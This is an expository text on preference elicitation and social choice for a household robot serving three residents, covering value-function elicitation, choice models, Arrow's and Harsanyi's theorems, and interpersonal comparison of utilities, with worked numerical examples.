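The robot also needs a score from 0 to 1 for each level of an attribute. It can find these scores by midvalue splitting, which repeatedly divides a range into two changes that the user values equally. Suppose the noise at Ben's desk is 70 decibels when the robot vacuums and 30 when it waits, and these levels score 0 and 1. The robot asks, "At what level in between would a drop from 70 to that level be worth as much to you as a drop from that level to 30?" Ben says 55, which scores 0.5. The robot then splits each half in the same way, and he gives 63 and 45, which score 0.25 and 0.75. If the mop produces 42 decibels, a straight line between the scores for 45 and 30 gives it a score of 0.8. As a check, the robot asks Ben whether going from 63 to 55 is worth as much to him as going from 55 to 45.

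Analysts often start by proposing a midpoint and asking whether the client agrees. In an experiment with 320 people, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025, *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*) found that this starting point could change the value functions and the overall values of the options. The consistency check may miss the error, because a bad first midpoint can shift all the later ones with it. Offering both a high and a low starting point, or none at all, reduced the bias. The robot should therefore ask Ben for a level instead of suggesting one. It could also play him the sounds, since few people know how loud 55 decibels is.

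To find a user's utilities, the robot can ask her about the gamble that defines them, a method analysts call the standard gamble. It might ask Chloe, "Shall I mop, or would you rather take a 90% chance that everything goes as well as possible and a 10% chance that everything goes as badly as possible?" She chooses the gamble at 90% but prefers mopping at 60%. The robot tries percentages in between until she can't decide, at about 77%, which gives mopping its utility of 0.77.

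### Learning from choices

Most people find it easier to say which of two actions they prefer than to say by how much. Greco's method, robust ordinal regression, builds on the observation that decision makers are more confident making decisions than explaining them. It takes a few comparisons between whole options and considers every value function consistent with them. One option is "necessarily" at least as good as another if it scores at least as high under all of these functions, and "possibly" so if it does under at least one.

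For example, suppose the robot knows the scores of the three actions but not Ben's weights, and Ben says he would rather it wait than vacuum. For him, the value of waiting equals his weight for quiet, and the value of vacuuming equals the sum of his other two weights, so his weight for quiet must exceed 0.5. Any user whose weight for quiet is above about 0.38 prefers mopping to vacuuming, so the robot can infer, without asking, that Ben does too. It can't yet tell whether he prefers mopping to waiting.

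This reasoning treats every answer as reliable, but people misspeak, misunderstand and change their minds over small differences. The usual remedy is the logistic choice model, also known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(user chooses a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[v(a) − v(b)]))

The number β describes how closely a user's choices follow the user's values. At β = 0, the user chooses at random. With a large β, the user almost always picks the action with the higher value. With β = 5, Ben would choose waiting over the vacuum 88% of the time, since he values them at 0.70 and 0.30. He would choose between the mop and waiting almost at random.

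The robot can use the model in reverse to infer a user's weights from his answers. Suppose Ben has just moved in, and the robot considers three profiles equally likely: Ana's weights, Chloe's weights, and Ben's actual weights. It asks whether he would rather it vacuumed or waited, and he chooses waiting. To apply Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies the probability of each profile by the chance that someone with that profile would give this answer, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

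| Profile | Weights: safety, quiet, cleanliness | Before | Chance of this answer | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety first | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 33% | 2% | 2% |
| Quiet first | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 33% | 88% | 93% |
| Cleanliness first | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 33% | 5% | 5% |

A real robot would consider hundreds of possible sets of weights, but the calculation is the same.

The choice of question makes a big difference. If the robot had asked Ben to choose between the mop and the vacuum, and he had picked the mop, the quiet-first profile would have risen only to 67%. The robot can work out in advance which question will probably teach it most. Write p_k for the probability of profile k, P_k for the chance that someone with that profile picks the first option, and H(P) = −P log₂P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P) for the uncertainty about a yes-or-no answer. The expected information from a question is then

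I = H(Σ p_k P_k) − Σ p_k H(P_k)

The first term is the robot's overall uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the profile, which is just noise. Before Ben has answered anything, asking him to choose between vacuuming and waiting has an expected gain of 0.59 bits, compared with 0.33 for mopping or vacuuming and 0.12 for mopping or waiting. The best question is one whose answer is nearly certain under each profile but differs sharply between profiles.

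### Learning from behaviour and from conversation

A robot can avoid questions altogether by watching what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the scores that would make someone's behaviour sensible. With more than two actions available, the logistic model becomes

P(a) = exp(βv(a)) / Σ_b exp(βv(b))

and the sum runs over everything the person could have done. The robot looks for the weights under which the observed actions are most probable. For longer tasks, such as cleaning a whole flat, it applies the same formula to entire sequences of actions.

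It is often hard for the robot to know what else a person could have done. With her true weights and β = 5, Ana would mop up a spill about 18% of the time and usually use the vacuum. But if the vacuum is too heavy for her to lift, she will mop every time, and a robot that leaves this out of its model will overestimate how much she values quiet. Similarly, if Ben walks past a puddle during a call, he may be busy rather than indifferent to the puddle. The robot can avoid this problem by asking users what it should do, because it can lift the vacuum even if they can't.

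Speech is the most natural way for users to tell a robot what they want, especially for older users. *On Teaching Multi-Criteria Decision Making with a Robot Assistant* proposes using NAO, a small humanoid robot, to learn one person's criteria through questions and answers and then recommend investment funds. Civit (2026), in *Learning Preferences and Resolving Conflicts in Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, plans a system in which a language model asks users about their preferences and reasons, and updates the robot's model of those users when they object to a decision. Both systems are designs, and it is not yet known how accurately they recover a person's preferences.

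A language model can make the questions more pleasant, but someone still has to turn the replies into numbers. In *A Measure to Match Robot Plans to Human Intent*, Shaikh and Goodrich tell a robot that stealth is very important, speed only slightly important and safety somewhat important. They encode this as 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, and say that they chose the numbers themselves. A language model that did the same for Ana would be using direct importance ratings, which ignore ranges. It would do better to turn her remarks into a choice and check it with her: "So you'd put up with the vacuum during Ben's call if it meant a dry floor?"

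### From a ranking to scores

Users who can't give numbers can often still rank their reasons. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (Civit, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes how to turn such rankings into base scores for a robot that chooses by weighing arguments. In gradual argumentation, each argument has a base score between 0 and 1 and can support or attack an option or another argument. A formula then calculates each option's strength after all the support and attacks.

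Their example is a robot that feeds a patient and must choose between a slow and a fast pace. There are six arguments, such as the risk of swallowing problems, the need to avoid stress, and boredom. The patient ranks them, and may say that one is "much more" important than the next. Each ordinary step down the ranking adds a distance δ, and each "much more" step adds a larger distance Δ. The top arguments start at distance 1. An argument at distance d gets the score

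⊥ + (⊤ − ⊥)(D − d)/(D − 1)

where ⊤ and ⊥ are the highest and lowest scores allowed and D is the distance of the bottom arguments. Suppose the patient puts the two safety arguments far above two about relaxation, and those just above two about enjoyment. With δ = 1, Δ = 3 and limits of 0.8 and 0.2, the distances are 1, 4 and 5, so the scores are 0.8, 0.35 and 0.2. The slow pace then has a strength of 0.54 and the fast one 0.40. With a base score of 0.5 for every argument, the fast pace had narrowly won.

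The method requires much less of the patient than a trade-off question does, but it still needs numbers. In the example, the robot asks about strength of preference when it confirms with the patient that a "much more" step is three times an ordinary one. The designer chooses the limits, and Civit and colleagues found that such choices sometimes reverse the decision. The ranking also has no ranges, so the robot can't learn from "Avoiding stress matters more than avoiding boredom" how much boredom is worth a little less stress.

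To test the method, Civit and colleagues generated 30,000 random combinations of rankings and design choices, and compared the decisions produced by three formulas for combining arguments. With limits placed symmetrically around 0.5, two of the formulas agreed 98% of the time, and the third agreed with them about 85% of the time. This comparison measures how much the choice of formula affects the decisions. Checking whether the scores match what any patient wants would require a study with patients.

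### Acting on uncertain weights

Even after these questions, the robot will know Ben's weights only roughly. *Eliciting Rational Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation* (2025) notes that people often struggle to give an argument an exact weight, and proposes asking for an interval instead. In *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences*, Chen, Boggess and colleagues show how a robot can plan with such intervals.

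In their example, a rescue robot needs a short route that also avoids fires. Its user gives distance a weight between 0.2 and 0.7, and risk a weight between 0.5 and 0.9. Since the two must sum to 1, the possible pairs run from 0.2 for distance and 0.8 for risk to 0.5 for each. The robot finds the best route for each of these extremes and calculates its expected distance and risk. This gives a range of 6.66 to 8.89 road blocks for distance and 0 to 1.12 fire zones for risk. An optimiser then looks for the largest set of moves it can permit at each junction while keeping every resulting route within both ranges. Here it permits two routes, so if fire blocks one, the robot can take the other without asking the user again.

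The ranges also permit a route as long as the safe one and as risky as the short one, although no user would want it. A designer should therefore check separately that no permitted plan is worse than another in every respect.

The method can handle some large problems but not others. On a laptop, Chen and colleagues solved a drone surveillance problem with 113,901 states in under a minute, but after an hour they had no solution to a team-formation problem with 12,475 states.

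In an online test of the approach, 100 people each expressed preferences about distance, risk and collecting packages in four ways: by typing in weights, rating each objective, comparing pairs of objectives, and comparing pairs of routes. The four sets of weights together gave an interval for each objective's weight. Across three maps, participants preferred the plan based on their own answers over an arbitrary one 63% of the time. The difference from chance is statistically clear, but an arbitrary plan is a weak baseline, and participants still preferred it in more than a third of the comparisons. When participants compared a single route with a map showing several permitted routes, 71% of their answers rated the map as more informative, but they didn't significantly prefer it overall.

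Suppose the robot in the hallway example knows that Ben's weight for quiet is between 0.65 and 0.80, with the rest split two to one between safety and cleanliness. The vacuum is his worst option throughout this range, so the robot can rule it out as his favourite. But his favourite changes from mopping to waiting as that weight rises past 0.74, so the robot has to decide whether to knock on his door and ask.

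It should ask if the expected improvement in the decision exceeds the cost of the interruption. To keep the sums short, suppose that only Ben's values matter and that his weight for quiet is equally likely to be 0.70 or 0.80. At 0.70, mopping is worth 0.73 to him and waiting 0.70. At 0.80, mopping is worth about 0.75 and waiting 0.80. If the robot doesn't ask, its best choice is to wait, which is worth 0.75 on average. If it asks first, it can mop in the first case and wait in the second, for an average of 0.765. The answer is therefore worth 0.015. The mop's noise alone costs Ben about 0.15, so if a knock disturbs him even a tenth as much as mopping, the robot shouldn't ask. (This assumes that the whole range from worst to best is worth the same to him under either set of weights.)

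Asking is worthwhile if the robot does it at breakfast instead, because the interruption is then almost no trouble and the answer can guide how the robot handles many later spills, until Ben's preferences change. Asking is also worthwhile when the stakes are higher, as when the robot doesn't know how bad a fall would be for Ana. With several users, a question is worth asking only if the answer could change the choice for the group, however much it would teach the robot about one of them.

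### When several people share the robot

With three residents, the robot also has to know whose preferences it is learning. Suppose Ben switches off the vacuum from the hallway panel and the robot attributes the choice to Chloe. It then has a wrong model of Chloe and has learned nothing about Ben. If the robot can't tell who used the panel, it should ask or treat the signal as weak evidence about each resident. Pooling everyone's choices into one profile would be worse, because it produces weights that describe none of the residents and hides the conflict the robot is supposed to resolve.

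Intervals can also hide disagreement between users. Chen and colleagues suggest that weights from several decision makers could form a range, like the uncertain weights of one person. For Ana and Ben, the range would run from 0.2 to 0.7 for safety and from 0.1 to 0.7 for quiet. More questions can narrow a range that comes from uncertainty, but not this one, because it comes from Ana and Ben's disagreement. The robot should keep a separate interval for each of them and use the aggregation rule to handle the disagreement.

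The residents will also supply very different amounts of data. If Chloe corrects the robot forty times a month and Ana five times, a model fitted to all the corrections counts Chloe eight times as heavily, although nobody decided that she should have a larger person weight. Separate models avoid this but leave Ana's less certain. A common statistical fix is to pull uncertain estimates towards the average user, which would understate Ana's concern about falling precisely because it is unusual. It would be better to spend the next few questions on her. (Ben may also exaggerate how much he minds the noise, which no amount of honest data from the others will reveal.)

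Some users can't answer the robot's questions. A baby can't award swing points, and someone with advanced dementia may not follow a question about an imaginary hallway. The robot then needs a proxy, a person who answers on the user's behalf. Civit points out that in care settings the caregiver has expertise about the task, while the care recipient experiences the result. For example, a caregiver may push for more exercise and the patient may resist. If the robot asks the caregiver "What should I do?", the answer may mix a prediction of what the patient would choose, a judgement of what is good for the patient, and the caregiver's own wish for easier work. The robot should ask about these separately and, if the caregiver is also a user, record that wish under the caregiver's name.

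The household can test a proxy while the person can still answer. Suppose Ana's daughter predicts her mother's answers to twenty choices, and Ana then answers them herself. The robot can use the number of matches to decide how far to trust the daughter later, with a lower β if fewer answers match. In Ben's example, one answer raised the probability of the quiet-first profile from 33% to 93%. The same answer from a proxy with β = 2 would raise it only to 63%. The robot should still take the person's own reactions into account. Someone who can't discuss trade-offs may flinch at the vacuum or choose between two cups held in front of them, and a baby may wake up crying when there is noise.

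Finally, preferences can reveal private facts. Chloe may infer from Ana's high weight for safety that Ana has been falling, which Ana may not have told her. If the robot asks its questions in the kitchen, everyone hears the answers, which may change what people say. Even if the profiles are secret, Chloe can guess that Ben has a regular appointment if the robot always refuses to vacuum at three on Thursdays. Civit wants robots to explain their decisions so that users can correct them, but an explanation that cites Ben's weights also discloses them. The robot could show each resident their own profile in full and tell the others only that somebody needs quiet, though in a household of three they will probably know who it is.

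## Why add up the users' scores, and what does the sum assume?

Once the robot has a profile of each resident, it needs a rule for combining them. The simplest rules use only each resident's ranking of the actions. Ana and Chloe both put vacuuming first, mopping second and waiting third. Ben puts mopping first, waiting second and vacuuming third.

### What rankings can settle

If the robot counts first choices, vacuuming wins by two to one. A Borda count uses the whole ranking. With three actions, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. Vacuuming gets 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 points, mopping gets 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and waiting gets 1. So from the same rankings, vacuuming wins under one reasonable counting method and ties with mopping under another.

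The tie also depends on how the residents rank waiting, which can't win because all three prefer mopping to it. If Ben moved waiting from second place to last, vacuuming would have 5 points and mopping 4, even though nobody had changed their preference between vacuuming and mopping.

The robot could avoid this problem by comparing the actions two at a time and following the majority, but the majority's preferences can form a cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. In the hallway, the majority prefers vacuuming to mopping and mopping to waiting. Suppose instead that Chloe ranked waiting first, vacuuming second and mopping third. Ana and Chloe would then outvote Ben to put vacuuming above mopping, Ana and Ben would outvote Chloe to put mopping above waiting, and Ben and Chloe would outvote Ana to put waiting above vacuuming.

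Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every rule based on rankings has some flaw of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

- The rule works whatever rankings the users have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- If every user strictly prefers one action to another, the rule ranks that action higher.
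- There is no user whose strict preferences always prevail.
- The order of any two actions depends only on how the users rank those two.

With three or more actions, no rule meets all five conditions. The Borda count fails the fifth, and majority voting fails the second. Always copying Ana's ranking fails only the fourth.

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of people produces no circles if their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be put in one line so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, in either direction. The real hallway preferences are single-peaked when the actions are lined up by loudness. Ana's and Chloe's favourite is at the loud end and Ben's is in the middle. The imaginary Chloe who ranked waiting first doesn't fit this pattern, because she likes both ends better than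 the middle. A designer can't count on single-peaked preferences, because when three people each want the robot's help first, there may be no natural way to line up the possible orders of service.

Another response is to question the conditions. *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* (Maskin, 2024) argues that the last one is unjustifiably strong and that the impossibility disappears when it is suitably modified. But any rule that combines only rankings ignores how strongly each user prefers one action to another.

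Users could instead grade each action on a shared scale from "excellent" to "terrible", and the robot could rank the actions by their median grades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this method meets all five conditions, adapted to grades, when the number of users is odd. But if Ana grades the vacuum "excellent" and Chloe grades it "good", the median is "good" whether Ben grades it "poor" or "terrible". Also, if the users mean very different things by "good", their grades carry no more information than rankings do, and a result closely related to Arrow's applies again.

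### Adding the scores

The robot also has numerical scores, so it can simply add them. With equal person weights, the group values are:

| Action | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Group value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| Mop | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 1.92 |
| Wait | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Vacuuming beats mopping by 0.08. It scores 0.30 higher for Ana and 0.21 higher for Chloe, but 0.43 lower for Ben. Mopping would win if Ben's scores counted only about 19% more than the others'. Ben's own concern for safety also accounts for the entire lead. Without that term in his score, the two actions tie at 1.80, so his preference on noise is outweighed partly because he cares whether Ana falls.

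The economist Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when users have numerical scores, if nobody can compare the units of different users' scores. Suppose the robot doubles all of Ben's scores. They still describe the same preferences, with the same relative strengths, but the totals are now 2.30 for vacuuming and 2.65 for mopping. The sum is meaningful only if someone has decided how a unit on Ben's scale compares with a unit on Ana's. Giving each person equal weight is one such decision, and it needs to be justified just as unequal weights do.

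### Averaging the weights instead

A designer might prefer to store one profile for the whole household. The residents' average weights are 0.40 for safety, 0.33 for quiet and 0.27 for cleanliness. An imaginary resident with these weights would value vacuuming at 0.67, mopping at 0.64 and waiting at 0.33. These are the group values divided by three, so the ranking is the same. The reason is that the order of addition doesn't matter:

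Σ_i Σ_j w_ij v_j(a) = Σ_j (Σ_i w_ij) v_j(a)

Here w_ij is user i's weight for attribute j, and v_j(a) is the score of action a on that attribute. The step from left to right is possible only because v_j is the same for every user, so all the users must agree on how good each level of noise, safety and cleanliness is.

Suppose the users disagree about noise. Ben's headset filters out the mop, so its 42 decibels are as good as silence to him, and he gives it 1 for quiet instead of 0.8. Mopping is now worth 0.87 to him, which raises its group value to 2.06, so mopping beats vacuuming. If the designer averages the quiet scores as well as the weights, the mop gets 0.87 for quiet and a total of 1.99, so the robot vacuums.

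The average profile gives the wrong result because the only resident with an unusual score for the mop also cares most about quiet, and averaging scores and weights separately loses that connection. The designer could fix this by weighting each resident's quiet score by that resident's weight for quiet, but that amounts to adding up the individual scores. Averaging the profiles is also unreliable if any user needs a multiplicative formula. Keeping three profiles and combining their scores at the end is simpler, and it also lets the robot report who loses by its choice.

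### Harsanyi's argument for a sum

The robot needs a reason to add the three residents' scores, because it could combine them in other ways, such as multiplying. Multiplying gives 0.26 for mopping, 0.22 for vacuuming and 0.01 for waiting, so the robot would mop.

The economist John Harsanyi gave an answer in 1955 that starts from choices with uncertain outcomes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, consider it a strong candidate for the most important contribution to ethical theory in the last century. Applied to a robot, it has four premises:

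1. Each user's preferences among gambles fit expected utility theory.
2. The robot's ranking of gambles fits it too.
3. The users and the robot agree on the probabilities, which people who disagree about the facts will not.
4. The robot respects the Pareto principle. If every user is indifferent between two gambles, the robot ranks them equally. If some users prefer the first and nobody prefers the second, the robot ranks the first higher.

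It follows that a weighted sum of the users' utilities represents the robot's ranking:

U = Σ_i a_i u_i + b

Here u_i is the utility function of user i and a_i is that user's person weight, which must be positive. The constant b does not affect the ranking. If the robot satisfied only the indifference half of the Pareto principle, the formula would still be a weighted sum, but some weights could be zero or negative.

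Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof for two people that needs almost no mathematics. In the hallway example, let U(a, b) be the robot's utility for an outcome that gives Ana a utility of a and Ben a utility of b, with U(0, 0) = 0. The proof compares two coin tosses. In the first, Ana gets a and Ben gets b on heads, and both get 0 on tails. In the second, Ana gets a and Ben gets 0 on heads, and Ana gets 0 and Ben gets b on tails.

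Ana has an even chance of a in both tosses, and Ben has an even chance of b in both. Neither of them has any reason to prefer one toss, so by the Pareto principle the robot must rank them equally. Since the robot goes by expected utility,

½U(a, b) + ½U(0, 0) = ½U(a, 0) + ½U(0, b)

and therefore U(a, b) = U(a, 0) + U(0, b). Ana's part and Ben's part simply add.

Each part is proportional to that person's utility. By the definition of utility, Ana is indifferent between getting a utility of a for certain and a gamble that gives her 1 with probability a and 0 otherwise. If Ben gets 0 either way, he is indifferent too. The robot must therefore rank the certain outcome and the gamble equally, so U(a, 0) = a × U(1, 0). U(1, 0) is Ana's person weight. The same reasoning gives Ben's weight, so the robot's utility is the weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities.

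The argument depends mostly on the comparison of the two tosses. One fairness objection is based on the view that the first toss is better because it treats Ana and Ben alike however the coin lands.

The proof also assumes that any outcome for Ana can occur together with any outcome for Ben. This isn't true in a real hallway, where one vacuum makes noise for everybody. Harsanyi relied on the same assumption without stating it. Coulhon and Mongin (1989) judged his first proof faulty and supplied a general one. *More on Harsanyi's Utilitarian Cardinal Welfare Theorem* also contains a proof that doesn't need his unstated assumptions. The formula still holds without them, but the person weights may no longer be unique. If Ana and Chloe had identical utilities for everything the robot could do, the robot could move weight from one to the other without changing any decision.

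### Keeney's conditions

Keeney reached the same formula in 1975 by rewriting Arrow's conditions for utilities instead of rankings. There must be at least two users and two actions, and the rule must work whatever utilities the users have. If the group prefers one action to another, raising a user's utility for the preferred action must not reverse that preference. Removing an action must not change the group utilities of the remaining actions, except for their zero and unit. For any two actions, some combination of user utilities must make the group prefer the first to the second. No single user's preferences may always determine the group's.

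When outcomes are certain, many formulas for combining the users' scores are acceptable. Keeney proved that the group's score must never fall when one user's score rises, and that it must depend on at least two users' scores. Adding the hallway scores and multiplying them both meet these conditions, although the two methods favour different actions.

When outcomes are uncertain, Keeney makes the users' expected utilities the only inputs to the formula. Only a weighted sum then meets Keeney's five conditions, with no negative weights and at least two positive ones. If only expected utilities matter and every user is indifferent between two gambles, the gambles must be equally good for the group. This is the indifference half of Harsanyi's Pareto principle. Harsanyi's theorem then gives the weighted sum, so the five conditions add little beyond settling the signs of the weights.

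The person weights introduce interpersonal comparison, which none of the five conditions does on its own. To set the weights, somebody has to judge whether moving Ana from her worst outcome to her best matters more than doing the same for Ben. The conditions barely restrict that judgement. Weights of 0.98 for Ana and 0.01 each for Ben and Chloe satisfy the ban on dictators, because Ben and Chloe can still overrule Ana when her utilities for two actions differ by less than about 0.02. Any larger difference would decide the choice in her favour. *A Note on a Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility* proposes stronger versions of the ban that limit how much influence one person can have.

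### Does the sum measure welfare?

Harsanyi believed he had found a new foundation for utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best action is the one that produces the most total welfare. Sen and another economist, John Weymark, accepted the mathematics but rejected this interpretation. They argued that a utility function ranks gambles, and that nothing in the theorem shows it also measures how well off a person is.

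The difference can change what the robot does. Suppose Chloe is cautious, so that her utility is the square root of her value, while Ana's and Ben's utilities equal their values. Adding utilities gives 0.90 + 0.30 + 0.894 = 2.094 for vacuuming and 0.60 + 0.73 + 0.768 = 2.098 for mopping, so the robot mops. Nothing about the three actions is uncertain here, and Chloe wants a clean floor as strongly as before. But her dislike of gambles has shrunk the gap between her scores for the two actions from 0.21 to 0.13, which is enough for the sum to favor mopping, the action Ben prefers.

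Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, distinguish two objections. One is Sen's objection that the theorem contains "no independent concept of individual utilities" whose sum could be social welfare. Utilitarians before Harsanyi used "utility" to mean something like happiness, whereas the utilities in the theorem come from choices among gambles.

Weymark objects that the plain sum reflects a convenient way of writing the preferences down. If the robot squares Ana's expected utility for each whole gamble, the squares rank the gambles in the same order. A robot that stored these squares and took their square roots before adding would make the same choices, but its formula would no longer be a plain sum of the stored numbers. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) traces the dispute to a mismatch between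 expected utility theory, which the critics regard as a theory about order alone, and utilitarianism, which requires differences in utility to be meaningful.

Harsanyi replied that Sen was arguing over a label. If we always choose the policy with the highest weighted sum of utilities, and those utilities represent people's interests in the calculation, he saw no reason not to call them welfare. He called this refusal a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks that Harsanyi missed Sen's point, but defends him anyway. On this view, "well-being" had no definite scale before decision theory provided one, so expected utility would be one legitimate way to make a vague word precise. Similarly, one box can be "twice the size" of another in side length, surface area or volume, and there is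 no fact about which is the real size until somebody chooses.

This defence is weaker in the hallway example than in general, because the robot already has another scale, Chloe's value function. Sen could argue that this function is the independent measure that Harsanyi's theorem lacks. Harsanyi could reply that the function is no better a guide to her welfare than her choices among gambles. Neither argument is obviously wrong.

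Fleurbaey and Mongin give a better reply than Harsanyi's. They grant Sen an independent measure of welfare and imagine an observer who ranks risk-free outcomes by adding up the users' welfare. They then assume that this observer can also rank gambles in a way that satisfies expected utility theory and the indifference half of the Pareto principle. By Harsanyi's theorem, the observer's ranking of risk-free outcomes must then follow a weighted sum of utilities as well as the sum of welfare. If the users' welfare levels can vary independently enough, the two sums can give the same ranking only if each user's utility is a straight-line function of that user's welfare.

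Chloe's utility is a curved function of her value, so a robot that treats her values as her welfare has to break one of the conditions in some cases. If Chloe were alone in the house with the vacuum that clogs one time in five, a robot that maximised expected total value would vacuum even though she, the only person affected, wanted it to mop. A designer who agrees with Sen must either overrule Chloe's caution in such cases or stop ranking gambles by expected utility.

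Fleurbaey and Mongin's argument is also limited because it allows unequal person weights, which ordinary utilitarianism does not. Requiring impartiality creates a different problem. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that if it never matters who has which level of welfare, then everyone's utility must be essentially the same function of welfare. They call it incredible that everyone would then have the same attitude to risk, and this doesn't fit a household where Chloe is cautious and Ben is bold.

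### What a designer can conclude

A designer who accepts Harsanyi's premises has a strong reason to rank uncertain actions by a weighted sum of utilities, because any other kind of ranking will conflict with the premises in some cases. For example, suppose Ana and Chloe both want help, and the robot can either toss a coin to decide whom to help fully, or divide its time and give each a utility of 0.45. The toss gives each an even chance of 1 or 0, an expected utility of 0.5, so both prefer it. A robot that maximised the expected product of their utilities would divide its time, because the product is 0 whichever way the coin lands. The designer may still want that result, so that neither user ends up with nothing, but it goes against a preference that both users share.

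The theorem concerns utilities, but the hallway total of 2.00 is a sum of values, so the theorem does not directly justify it. Harsanyi also used a result by Marcus Fleming that involves no gambles. Its main premise, separability, is that if two outcomes differ only for Ana and Ben, which one is better must not depend on how Chloe is doing. If there are also at least three people and some technical conditions hold, a sum again represents the ranking.

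Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show how the designer can get the scores in this sum. The designer picks a small improvement for Ana as the unit and finds an improvement for Ben that matters just as much. Starting from there, the designer finds a further improvement for Ben that matters as much as the first, and repeats this up his scale. The designer builds Chloe's scale the same way, and uses one of Ben's steps to measure the rest of Ana's. Each person's score is the number of steps, and every step matters equally, so the scores can be added.

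But these steps measure how much the designer thinks each improvement matters, which may not match the users' own value scales. A designer who thinks that raising Ana from 0.1 to 0.2 matters more than raising her from 0.8 to 0.9 could satisfy separability and still reject the total of 2.00. To add the hallway values as they stand, the designer must also assume that equal steps on a user's value scale count equally wherever they start.

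The users may also lack some of the preferences that the theorem requires. Chloe might be unable to say how she feels about gambles on her guests' evening. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon extend the theorem to people who can't compare every pair of options, and get a set of weighted sums instead of one. If Chloe's answers fit both her values and their square roots, the robot has two sums to consider. Vacuuming scores higher under one and mopping under the other, so the robot can't rank the two until Chloe or someone else makes a further judgement.

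## How can one user's gain be compared with another's loss?

The unit of each resident's utility function is arbitrary, so adding the residents' scores requires choosing how one person's unit compares with another's, as MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord explain in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*.

In the hallway totals, a full swing from the worst level of every attribute to the best counts the same for everyone. A score of 0 means the worst level of safety, quiet and cleanliness, which the clogged vacuum produces, and a score of 1 means the best level of all three, as if the robot could vacuum in silence. Ana's weights show how she divides this swing among the attributes, but not how much the whole swing matters to her. For her, it lowers the chance of a slip that could break her hip, while for Ben it mostly means a phone call without vacuum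 noise. Equal person weights treat the two swings as equally important, which many people would doubt.

### Scaling by the actions on offer

A designer might find a silent vacuum too unrealistic to use as a reference point, and use only the three real actions instead. Each user's favourite action then scores 1 and their least favourite scores 0. Economists call adding up these scores relative utilitarianism.

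| Action | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Mop | 0.63 | 1 | 0.65 | 2.28 |
| Wait | 0 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.93 |

Mopping now wins. Ben's original scores span 0.43, from 0.30 to 0.73, while Ana's span 0.80 and Chloe's 0.60. Stretching every span to 1 magnifies Ben's preferences most, so a given difference in his original scores counts 1.86 times as much as the same difference in Ana's and 1.40 times as much as in Chloe's.

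Suppose the household then loses its warning sign, so waiting is no longer possible. With two actions left, each user's favourite scores 1 and the other action scores 0, so vacuuming beats mopping by 2 to 1. The robot switches from mopping to vacuuming because it has lost an action it would have rejected anyway.

With only two actions, this scaling turns the sum into a majority vote, so it can produce the same cycles as majority voting. MacAskill and colleagues show that any scaling based on statistics of the currently available options can produce such cycles.

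Vetschera, Sarabando and Dias (2014), in *Levels of incomplete information in group decision models*, simulated how often the ranking of two options depends on a third. They generated random scores for groups of three to nine people with five to twenty options, and scaled each person's scores to run from 0 to 1. They then removed each option in turn, rescaled the scores, and checked which pairs of remaining options had swapped places. About a quarter of the possible swaps occurred, and more when the program had less exact information about people's scores. Many of these swaps would not matter in practice, such as one between 17th and 18th place. Removing an option changes the scale only if it was somebody's best or worst, but in the hallway this is true of all three actions.

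The problem is hard to avoid because the robot can't establish that Ben prefers mopping to vacuuming more strongly than Ana prefers the reverse without measuring both preferences against something other than those two actions. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, accept that comparisons based on people's preferences must therefore violate Arrow's condition that the order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

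But a designer can still define the scale by two fixed outcomes, as in the original totals. Losing the sign then changes nothing, and vacuuming still beats mopping by 2.00 to 1.92. The attribute scores would also need a global scale.

A scale with fixed outcomes also lets a decision matter more to one user than to another. Suppose Ben has no calls today and values mopping only 0.01 more than vacuuming on that scale, so his preference barely counts. If the robot instead rescales his values over those two actions, the gap becomes 1, as large as the gap for someone who might break a hip.

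Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, defend scaling each person's utilities from 0 to 1 as an ethical judgement. They measure how strongly a person prefers one option to another by how large an increase in the chance of getting their best outcome instead of their worst would be worth as much to them. When two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent, Karni and Weymark require the two options to rank equally. Adding this condition to Harsanyi's premises makes all the person weights equal.

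They acknowledge that their scale treats people as having the same capacity for well-being even if they do not, and cite the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that equal capacity for satisfaction rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". Assuming equal capacity is a reasonable default when nobody knows whose life an outcome affects more. It is harder to defend when the robot knows that one user could go to hospital and another could lose ten minutes.

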